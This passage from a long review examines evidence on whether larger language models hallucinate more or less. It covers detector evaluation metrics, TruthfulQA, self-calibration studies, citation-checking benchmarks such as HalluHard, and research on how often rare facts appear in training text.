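### Why the DeepMind detectors scored worse on larger models

Hron and colleagues trained detectors to find hallucinations in the output of their own models. One kind judged the completed triplet, and another judged each token of the answer from the model's internal activity as it generated the answer. They trained each kind in two ways, either adding a small output layer to the frozen model or adjusting every parameter of a copy. The fully adjusted detectors did better. They trained each detector on one model's answers, with five per question, and tested it on answers held out from training.

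The detectors' accuracy rose with the size of the model they were checking. Hron and colleagues rightly distrusted this result. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate. They turned instead to two other quantities:

- **Recall** is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged answers that are actually wrong.

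A detector usually gives each answer a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold the user chooses. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct answers. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it measures the detector's overall performance. By this measure, detectors did worst on the largest models and best on the smallest. Hron and colleagues concluded that larger models' hallucinations are harder to detect.

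A caption in the paper justifies the measure by claiming that it does not depend on how common hallucinations are. It does. Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers, and suppose it checks 1,000 answers from each of two models:

| | Half the answers wrong | 5% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 400 of 500 | 40 of 50 |
| Correct answers flagged | 50 of 500 | 95 of 950 |
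| Precision | 400 / 450 = 0.89 | 40 / 135 = 0.30 |

The detector recognises errors equally well in both columns. Its precision drops because the better model produces far more correct answers that the detector can flag by mistake.

The area under the precision-recall curve also falls when errors are rarer. A detector that assigns scores at random has a precision equal to the frequency of errors at every threshold, so its expected area is also equal to that frequency, as *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020) explains. Random guessing therefore scores 0.50 on the model that is wrong half the time and 0.05 on the model that is wrong 5% of the time. The drop is smaller for a useful detector, but still large. Suppose the share of errors caught by the detector in the table equals its false-alarm rate raised to the power 0.097, which gives a smooth curve through the point where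 it catches 80% of errors with a 10% false-alarm rate. Its area is then about 0.93 at a 50% error rate and 0.74 at 5%, even though only the error rate differs.

*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tested whether signs of uncertainty could predict which correct answers about medical images would turn wrong after a change to the multiple-choice options. For one model, about 16% turned wrong under one change and 88% under another. From the first change to the second, the best prediction method's area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.416 to 0.929. But the method got worse at ranking the failures above the other answers, falling from 0.814 to 0.668 on a measure that doesn't depend on how common failures are.

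Such scores are easy to misjudge without knowing what share of the answers were hallucinations. The detector in *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) scored 0.69 on one set of questions with the smallest Phi-3 model. That is only slightly above chance, because 65% of the answers were hallucinations and random scores would have reached about 0.65.

Hron and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that differences in hallucination rate strongly affected the detectors, and that they did not adjust for this. Rarer errors may also have affected training, since a detector for a model that is rarely wrong has few errors to learn from. Some of the decline may still be real, but the published scores are not enough to separate it from the effect of rarer errors.

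Low precision is a problem for anyone who has to check the flagged answers. In the example above, 70% of the warnings for the better model are false alarms. The share is this high because the model makes few errors. It does not mean that each error is harder to detect.

### Comparisons that error frequency does not distort

A fair comparison needs a measure that stays the same when only the frequency of errors changes. The usual choice is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) confirms that AUROC has this meaning regardless of how many answers are wrong. Researchers could also test on samples in which exactly half the answers are wrong.

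The models should also differ in little besides size, answer the same questions, and have their own answers judged by the same type of detector. There must be enough right and wrong answers. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) asked two small models 200 trivia questions each and got only 5 to 12 correct answers, which left some of its AUROC values with error margins up to 0.36 wide.

No study here repeats the DeepMind experiment with these corrections, but several meet some of the conditions. The broadest, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), tested 80 models with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters on a difficult multiple-choice exam. It compared three signs of uncertainty: the probability a model assigned to its own words, the confidence it stated as a number, and hedges such as "probably". With the first two, larger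 models were generally better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest models were often close to chance, and the gains levelled off towards 32 billion parameters.

The trend partly reversed for hedging language because the scoring program treated replies as uncertain when they ignored the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty. Small models often gave such replies, and many of them were wrong. Tao and colleagues also found that post-training improved both calibration and ranking in Qwen3, unlike in the GPT-4 chart from 2023. All the models did better on reasoning subjects than on knowledge-heavy ones such as law and history, where errors of recall matter most.

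*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of size. Four of its models belong to the Pythia family, all trained on the same text. On 500 trivia questions, a simple confidence score separated errors from correct answers better as the models grew, with AUROC rising from 0.575 at 160 million parameters to 0.761 at 6.9 billion. Most of that gain came by 410 million. Detectors based on the models' internal activity did best at 1.4 billion parameters and worse at 6.9 billion. The study is small, and its text and table are inconsistent about the gap between the two methods for the largest model.

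Other studies test their own detectors on models of several sizes. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that most methods improved with model size in the Qwen3 family, though most of those had performed poorly on the smaller models. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) looked for hedging and checking in the written steps of reasoning models and also found higher detection scores for larger models. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) reported clearly better detection on science questions for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters than for one with 7 billion. By contrast, *HalluScan* (2026) found that detection, averaged over several methods and topics, fell to chance level between a smaller Qwen model and a larger one.

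| Study and detector | Models | AUROC, smallest model | AUROC, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues, confidence | Pythia, 160M to 6.9B | 0.575 | 0.761 |
| Roy and colleagues, internal activity | Pythia, 160M to 6.9B | 0.583 | 0.660 |
| *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, best method | Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B | 0.589 | 0.669 |
| *SELFDOUBT* | Qwen3-4B to GPT OSS 120B | 0.775 | 0.841 |
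| *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* | Qwen2.5, 7B to 14B | 0.820 | 0.897 |
| *HalluScan*, average of methods | Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.582 | 0.503 |

The comparisons across model families are less informative. On the same science questions, the method that scored 0.897 on the Qwen model with 14 billion parameters scored only 0.750 on a Llama model with 70 billion. Size can't explain that drop, since the method had scored higher on the larger Qwen model than on the smaller one.

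Several other results show little effect. In *DRIFT* (2026), detection stayed level on one set of questions and improved on another as models grew from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) found negligible differences between Llama models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. For models that handle images as well as text, *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that the choice of method affected AUROC far more than model size or generation did.

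These studies give little support to the idea that larger models make errors that are harder for programs to detect. In most of them, errors become easier to detect as models grow, or there is no clear change. However, AUROC compares wrong answers with right ones, so it can rise because a larger model becomes more confident when it is right, even if its wrong answers look the same as before.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports the highest AUROC values, but for true and false passages that the researchers supplied rather than the models' own answers. Across 25 models with up to 70 billion parameters, AUROC rose from between 0.86 and 0.91 for the smallest to nearly 0.98 for the largest. When the researchers applied their detector's signal to answers that one model had written itself, AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.477, no better than chance. The experiment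 therefore does not settle whether larger models' own mistakes are easier to detect, because the signal may become clearer with size only when the false text is someone else's.

A larger detector may not help much either. Hron and colleagues found that detectors worked better when training adjusted the whole model instead of a single layer, which is what they meant by a "larger" detector. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) varied the size of the model that did the checking. The area under the ROC curve differed by only 2.3 percentage points across an eighteen-fold range of model sizes, and within one family a checker with 8 billion parameters did worse on the main test than one with 3 billion.

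## Large and small models of the same family compared

Hron and colleagues trained models that were tiny by current standards and could not abstain. To see whether size also reduces errors in models that people use, researchers compare models from the same family, which a developer releases under one name in several sizes. Comparing a small Llama model with a large GPT model would mix the effect of size with differences in training text, cut-off date and post-training. Models in the same family usually share most of these.

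Models in the same family can differ in more than size. A developer may train a small model to imitate a larger one's answers, or give the two different amounts of text and post-training. Some families span several years of releases, so the largest model is also the newest. Two models may also differ in how often they decline a question or how much detail they include, and either can change the measured hallucination rate. The names of commercial models such as GPT-5, which OpenAI sells in nano, mini and standard versions, show only their order of size.

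### Questions that invite popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a well-known early comparison, asked models 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, and found that the largest models were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

Lin and colleagues had expected this, since a model that predicts web text better may also be more likely to repeat a popular falsehood. They tested several sizes of GPT-3 with the question of what happens if you smash a mirror. The answer from the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, was only that you smash a mirror. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's answer was that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the 175-billion-parameter model's was that you would have seven years of bad luck. Hron and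 colleagues could not have seen this effect, because their training data contained no false statements.

Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest GPT-3 and threw out those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. Because the questions were chosen this way, the test is a poor guide to how often a model errs overall, and the selection alone could make the largest GPT-3 look worse than the smaller ones. But the GPT-Neo/J models were not used to select questions, and they also got worse with size. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in questions from the test to turn them into ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models did better on the altered questions in every family, so awkward phrasing is unlikely to explain why they did worse on the originals.

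The scoring also helped the small models. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. Larger models were less truthful but more informative. The best result came from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. It answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% both truthfully and informatively. A person with internet access scored 94% and 87% on the same measures.

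Lin and colleagues later added results for newer systems, including WebGPT, which searches the web, and InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human feedback. These systems did better, which the researchers credited to the new methods, but they still scored far below humans. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI similarly found that the pretrained model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test and improved greatly after post-training. The evidence against larger models therefore applies mainly to pretrained models answering questions that many people get wrong.

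### Whether larger models recognise their own mistakes

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tested how well four models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Few other comparisons isolate the effect of size as well as this one, because the models shared a design, were each trained on 850 billion tokens (chunks of text), and were mostly tested before any post-training.

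The researchers had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true or false. They took the probability that the model gave to "true" as its confidence. In almost all cases, larger models judged their own answers better. Answers that a model rated above 50% were right more often than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the training target. The largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, but only 0.606 on a different task, completing the last word of a passage. Larger models generally transferred the skill to new tasks better than smaller ones. This counts against OpenAI's suggestion that a small model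 may more easily identify the limits of its knowledge.

The models were worse at rejecting all the options they were given. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last choice in a multiple-choice question with "none of the above", even the largest model avoided that option, and its accuracy and calibration fell. When they left the original options in place, larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones on TruthfulQA.

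Kadavath and colleagues also found that models of every size had more trouble sorting a large model's answers into right and wrong than a small model's. As the models grew, their answers became harder to judge, but they also became better judges, and the second effect was usually larger. A person checking the answers would not get that improvement in judgement, though the study did not test human judges. The small models' answers may have been easier to judge partly because so many were wrong. On programming tasks nearly all of them were, so a judge could do well by rejecting everything.

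They also looked briefly at models post-trained with human feedback. These models seemed very poorly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests. The loss of calibration in OpenAI's chart of GPT-4 therefore does not necessarily mean that post-training destroyed the model's information about its own uncertainty.

### From avoided questions to wrong answers

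Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Nature, 2024). They studied the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, from early models that only continued a text to larger ones trained to follow instructions, up to GPT-4. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, named cities near a given place, answered science questions and rearranged information. The researchers graded each item by how hard people would find it. For example, an addition counted as harder if it needed more carrying, and an anagram if it had more letters.

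The study classed each reply as correct, incorrect or avoidant. The larger, instruction-trained models gave more correct answers and avoided far fewer questions, but many of the answers they gave instead of avoiding a question were plausible and wrong. Like people, the models did better on easy items than on hard ones, but they still made mistakes on easy items, so a user could not assume that a model that solved a hard problem would get a simple one right. Rewording a question changed the newer models' answers less often, though some items remained sensitive to wording at every level of difficulty.

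An invented example shows what "less reliable" means here. Suppose an old model gets 20 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and avoids 60. Its successor gets 50 right and 45 wrong, and avoids 5:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20% | 50% |
| Share of wrong answers | 20% | 45% |
| Wrong share of attempts | 20 / 40 = 50% | 45 / 95 = 47% |
| Artificial Analysis hallucination rate | 20 / 80 = 25% | 45 / 50 = 90% |

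The new model answers many more questions correctly, and a slightly larger share of its answers are right. But a user who trusts every answer still receives more than twice as many false ones as with the older model. IBM's *Large(r) language models* described the finding as models becoming less reliable as they grow, which is fair only if a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

Zhou and colleagues also showed people questions with a model's replies and asked them to mark each reply as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say that they were unsure. Participants accepted roughly 10% to 40% of wrong answers as correct, depending on the task and its difficulty. The researchers concluded that scaling and instruction training had not produced a range of easy questions on which either the model made no errors or people caught them.

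In *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, an AlphaGalileo news release about the study, Schellaert concludes that user supervision is not the solution because people rely too much on the models. The experiment shows that people miss many errors. But its main results group people's judgements by task and difficulty, not by model, so they do not show that people miss a larger share of a large model's errors than of a small one's.

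The largest GPT models were also the newest and had the most post-training, so the trend in that family cannot be attributed to size. LLaMA and BLOOM are more useful for comparison because they include models of equal size with and without instruction training. The definition of "avoidance" also matters. An early model trained only to continue text may respond to a quiz question with another quiz question. If that counts as avoidance, the older models look cautious when they had merely failed to treat the question as a request for an answer, and a drop in avoidance among later models does not necessarily mean they have lost the ability to say "I don't know".

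Some later models fit the pattern. Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of conversations in which o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 made mistakes on easy tasks or attempted ones beyond their ability. They call these examples anecdotal, so we can't tell from them how common the problem was. The SimpleQA results are stronger evidence. OpenAI's o4-mini almost never abstained on that test and got most of the questions wrong.

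But its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained far more often with almost the same accuracy. Developers can evidently reverse the shift that Zhou and colleagues found, and nothing suggests that OpenAI did so by making the model smaller. Their study described many models of its period correctly, but its title suggests a general rule about scaling that later models have not followed.

### Conversations with checked citations

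Short questions leave out much of what people ask chatbots to do. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. It used 950 opening questions, 250 in each of the first three areas and 200 on programming. After each of the first two replies, a second language model wrote a follow-up question, so each conversation had three turns. Every question told the model being tested to cite sources for its factual claims.

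For law, research and medicine, a program then checked five claims from each reply:

1. It extracted a claim together with the source that the model had cited.
2. It searched the web for the source, up to five times, and read the full text, including PDF files.
3. It decided whether the source existed as cited and whether it supported the claim. If either check failed, the claim counted as a hallucination.

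To save money, Fan and colleagues used only 100 opening questions in each of these areas, which gave at most 1,500 claims per model per area. In programming they used all 200 and marked a whole reply as a hallucination if its code tried to install, import or call something that did not exist. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four areas' scores. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes the best system as wrong in nearly a third of all cases, but a case is a single claim in three of the areas and an entire reply in programming.

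| Hallucination rate (%) | Average | Programming | Law | Medicine | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 71.0 | 77.3 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9 | 54.7 | 63.5 | 92.7 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 50.3 | 52.8 | 92.8 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 64.8 | 41.2 | 46.9 | 83.8 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 36.8 | 46.4 | 72.7 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
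| GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search | 38.2 | 15.8 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5 | 62.5 | 67.1 | 95.7 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6 | 37.2 | 51.8 | 86.1 | 87.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 30.2 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 |

Hallucination rates fell from the smallest model to the largest in both families. The rate dropped 13.3 points from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5, with most of the drop coming from law and programming. In medicine, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 were level. The *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, HalluHard's website, therefore slightly overstates the results when it reports substantial improvements across all four areas. Google's Gemini 3 fits the same trend, with rates of 69.5% for Flash and 61.9% for Pro.

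News coverage often presents GPT-5-nano, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking as a series, at 85.1%, 71.8% and 53.8%. The first step is a change of size, but the second combines a new release with reasoning. With reasoning off, the new release lowered the rate by 13.0 points, and turning reasoning on lowered it by another 5.0. So on this test, a few months of development at OpenAI lowered the rate about as much as moving from its smallest GPT-5 to the standard one.

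These rates are much higher than the share of false statements in ordinary chatbot answers. A true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source does not support it, and a model without web search has to produce its citations from memory. Fan and colleagues also deliberately chose specialised material, taking half of their research questions from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

Small gaps between models are weak evidence of a real difference. The program agreed with human annotators on 97.0% of decisions about whether a source was correctly cited, and on 87.9% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about support. This check covered only ten replies, all on research questions. The follow-up questions also depended on each model's earlier replies, so the models did not answer identical questions after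 the first turn.

### What reasoning and web search changed

Reasoning helped some models much more than others. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 76.8%, against 75.8% for the company's chat version. Fan and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning on the legal questions. GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's error rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. However, it cited 1,073 different sources at the high setting, compared with 734 at the low one, and a longer answer with the same error rate gives the reader more false claims to catch.

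Web search halved the average for Claude Opus 4.5, from 60.0% to 30.2%. Nearly all of the improvement was in research and medicine. Claude's programming score got slightly worse, as did the legal score for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

Search was most effective at reducing citations to sources that do not exist or have the wrong details. On research questions, these errors fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Claims that the source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and that GPT cited research papers more often while Claude cited encyclopaedias more often. If so, some of Claude's lead comes from citing sources that were easier to access.

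The errors that remain after a model runs a search take more work to catch than an invented paper, which a reader can detect by looking up the title. In an example from *HalluHard*, a model cites the real SimpleQA paper but says that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A reader has to open the paper to notice this mistake.

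Hallucination rates in law, research and medicine also rose in later turns of a conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn came up again. In programming the rate fell, which Fan and colleagues attribute to narrower questions. A user may first ask for a whole program and later ask about a single function.

### Obscure subjects and invented ones

In a side test, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions to see when they would abstain. Some questions concerned real but obscure subjects, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations and works by little-known artists in local galleries. Others used the same wording but named papers and artworks the researchers had made up. The models tended to abstain on the invented subjects and to give wrong answers about the obscure ones.

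Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains nothing about an invented title but enough about an obscure one to make a guess worthwhile. The earlier example of the model that knows some Māori is similar. A larger model could therefore answer more questions correctly but also guess about more subjects it knows only slightly. The side test does not compare model sizes, so it does not show which effect is stronger. Fan and colleagues cite Ravichander and colleagues (2025), who found that larger models generally hallucinate less on questions they should answer, but not necessarily on those they should refuse.

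GPT-5.2 Thinking, the reasoning model, abstained significantly more often than GPT-5.2, especially on obscure subjects, whereas the DeepSeek models abstained less often with reasoning. This is further evidence that a model's tendency to abstain depends on how its developer trains it, and that neither size nor reasoning guarantees that tendency.

### Families in which size made little difference

*HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' statements against artificial worlds whose true state the researchers know. On its hardest settings, the larger and smaller models in two families hallucinated at almost the same rate. OpenAI's o3 hallucinated 15.5% of the time and o3-mini 17.0%. With reasoning on, the rate was 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5, which is newer than o3, had a rate of 17.1%.

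The averages combine settings with very different results. In one, o3 had a rate of 18.8% against 37.5% for o3-mini, while in another it did worse, at 31.2% against 23.8%. This subset also includes only settings in which at least five models had rates of 20% or more, so it leaves out easier material on which larger models might do better. And since the test supplies its own world, having memorised more facts should help a model less than it does in *HalluHard*.

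Results are also mixed among much smaller models. For ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, 11 open models from six families answered over 51,000 questions in 30 languages. The researchers based each question on a Wikipedia article and had a detector compare the answer with that article. Since the detector makes mistakes, they corrected its count:

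estimated rate = (precision × flagged tokens) / (recall × all tokens)

If the detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens with 60% precision, about 600 of the flags are right. If its recall is 80%, those 600 are 80% of all the hallucinated tokens, so about 750 of the 10,000 tokens, or 7.5%, are hallucinated.

The models' average hallucination rates ranged from 7% to 12%. In the Llama and Qwen families, the smaller model hallucinated significantly more. The two EuroLLM models did not differ significantly, and in Google's Gemma family the larger model hallucinated more, though both Gemma rates were low. When ul Islam and colleagues pooled all the models, those with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters did worse than those with 7 to 9 billion. The larger models' advantage was greatest in long answers and among models that support many languages.

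The pooled result is less firm than it looks because the 15 estimates each model contributed to the statistical test were not independent. They came from three versions of one detector applied to five batches of answers. The detector also matched human labels only moderately well, scoring 59 to 73 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

Another weakness of the correction is that it uses one precision figure per language for every model, even though precision falls when errors are rarer, as it did in the DeepMind experiment. The formula therefore removes too few false alarms from the better models' counts. If the detector treats text from both models in a family alike, the real differences within each family are wider than the published ones, including the Gemma difference, which favours the smaller model.

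## Common facts, rare facts and things that do not exist

Larger models improve most on facts that appear often in their training text and less on rare facts. They sometimes do worse than smaller models on questions about things that do not exist. Tests mix these questions in different proportions, which helps explain why larger models made far fewer errors on some tests and barely fewer on others.

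### How often the training text mentions a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, studied models whose developers had published the training text. They used software to identify the people, places and things mentioned in 2.1 terabytes of text. Then, for each trivia question they had collected, they counted the documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about which city Dante was born in.

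The count is rough, because a document can mention both without stating the fact. When Kandpal and colleagues read one such document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

Even so, the number of relevant documents predicted accuracy well. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was also over four times as accurate as the BLOOM model with 560 million parameters.

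People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had lost many documents but hardly changed on those that had lost only a few, because the first model had rarely got those right either.

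They then found that BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count. By extending that line, they estimated that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on these questions. (The paper's introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller.) The models they tested spanned a 300-fold range of sizes, and this figure is more than five million times the size of the largest. The estimate is more useful as evidence that accuracy on rare facts improved slowly with size than as a forecast of the size required.

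More text would probably not have helped much either. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large text collections and found that facts rare in one tended to be rare in the others.

### Popular and unpopular subjects

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) uses a measure of rarity that is easier to obtain, the monthly page views of a subject's Wikipedia article. Its test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions of 16 types, such as a person's occupation or a film's director, made from facts in the public database Wikidata. PopQA covers many more little-known subjects than earlier collections of questions.

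GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model answered 25%. On the 4,000 least popular questions, the scores were much closer, at 15% for a 6-billion-parameter model, 16% for the 20-billion-parameter model and 19% for GPT-3. Larger models improved mostly on questions about subjects with more than 10,000 page views a month.

Some of those correct answers probably required no memory of the fact. A person's name often hints at their nationality, and "red" is a reasonable guess when the question asks for a colour. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models can reliably recall somewhat less popular facts, but that no model of practical size could do the same for very obscure ones.

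Kandpal and colleagues were more positive about size, describing it as highly beneficial for rare facts even though the gains were slow. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. Kandpal's group discarded any question whose subject and answer never appeared together in the training text. Mallen and colleagues drew facts from a database without checking whether they appeared in the training text, so some of their questions may have covered facts missing from it, which extra parameters can't help with.

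Both teams found that letting a model look things up worked better than making it larger. With one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph per question, a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model beat unaided GPT-3 on the 4,000 least popular questions. On questions about popular subjects, though, a misleading paragraph sometimes made the large models less accurate.

### Facts that models store but fail to recall

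Models have improved a great deal since 2022, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) still describes failures on infrequently mentioned knowledge as persistent. A model can get a rare fact wrong because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. More parameters should fix the first problem but not necessarily the second.

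Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to tell the two apart. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles, for example that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, and tested 13 models on each fact in two ways:

- **Storage.** The model received the article's text up to the point just before the answer. It then either continued the text or answered a question about what came next. The fact counted as stored if the model gave the right answer in more than half of its gradable replies on either task.
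- **Recall.** The model answered four questions without the article. Two asked about the fact in the order the article gave it and two in reverse. The fact counted as known only if the model passed all four.

The researchers switched reasoning off for the storage test, so that a model could not work out an answer it had not stored. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 25% to 33%. Larger models stored more facts but were not necessarily better at recalling them.

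The scoring makes this gap look wider than it is. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. Suppose a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test. It would count as storing 99% of the facts but knowing only 66%, even with no special difficulty in recall. In practice, results on the same fact are correlated, so the distortion is smaller, but we can't tell from the headline figures alone how much of the gap is real.

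Other results in the study are better evidence of a recall problem. For the most advanced models, rare and popular facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage but often by more than 25 points in recall. The same strict scoring applied to both groups. Models also did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could pick it from a list. A list of plausible options should not have closed that gap if the models lacked the information.

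Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, and it helped most with rare facts and reversed questions. Repeated attempts may not recover the rest. *Inside-Out* (2025), which compared what models store with what they express, describes an extreme case in which a model had stored the correct answer but was very unlikely to produce it even once in many tries.

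Models of this generation have stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts on the test, although even the highest estimate mentioned earlier for GPT-5.5, 9.7 trillion parameters, is about 100,000 times below the 2022 figure of 10¹⁸. But Kandpal and colleagues measured answers to questions rather than storage, and models still answer questions about rare facts much less accurately than questions about common ones. Wikipedia facts are also relatively easy for models to store, because developers tend to favour Wikipedia when they assemble training text. A model may never store a fact that appears only on a single obscure web page.

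When models failed to recall a fact, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Fewer than 5% of replies were graded neither "correct" nor "incorrect", although the instructions asked only for a short answer, which may have discouraged models from saying they didn't know.

### The right subject with the wrong details

Longer answers give a model more chances to get a rare detail wrong. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) picked subjects at random from Wikidata and asked 25 models for a 200-word overview of each that included three specific details. For the actor Robin Williams, these were his occupation, birthplace and children.

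A program first compared each answer with a description of the subject and rejected any that seemed to be about something else. It then checked the three details in the remaining answers. On average, the models with 8 to 32 billion parameters got the subject wrong in 54.75% of the answers they attempted, compared with 11.91% for the larger commercial models. The gap was smaller for errors of detail, at roughly 52% compared with 27%.

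The comparison understates how much the larger models improved on details. The program checked details only when a model got the subject right, which the smaller models probably did mostly for well-known subjects. The larger models also got many obscure subjects right, and details about those are harder. Out of every 100 details requested in attempted answers, the smaller models got about 22 right and the larger ones about 64.

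Answers with two or three wrong details fell from 52.91% of those checked among the smaller models to 19.09% among the stronger ones, while answers with exactly one wrong detail rose from about 34% to 39.74%. A typical faulty answer from a strong model is therefore mostly correct. Some of these faults are omissions, because leaving out a requested detail was marked the same as getting it wrong.

The two groups consist of different families, so comparisons within a family are a better guide to the effect of size:

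| | Abstained | Wrong subject, share of attempts | Wrong details, share of those checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 43.6% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 37.9% | 10.9% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 55.9% | 49.6% | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 38.9% | 22.7% | 42.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.4% | 21.6% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 10.8% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.7% | 7.7% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 8.2% | 23.9% |

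In the first three families, the larger model made at most about half as many subject errors per attempt as the smaller one, while detail errors fell by a smaller proportion. In the GPT-5 family, both models made subject errors at about the same rate per attempt, but GPT-5-mini abstained on half the questions, presumably including many that it would have got wrong. Per 100 questions asked, GPT-5 attempted 40 more than GPT-5-mini and described the wrong subject about 7 times, compared with about 4 times for GPT-5-mini.

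The subject check, which relies on how closely an answer resembles the reference description, is the weaker part of this test. It agreed with human judges 79% of the time, compared with 88% for the check on details.

### Requests that no model can satisfy

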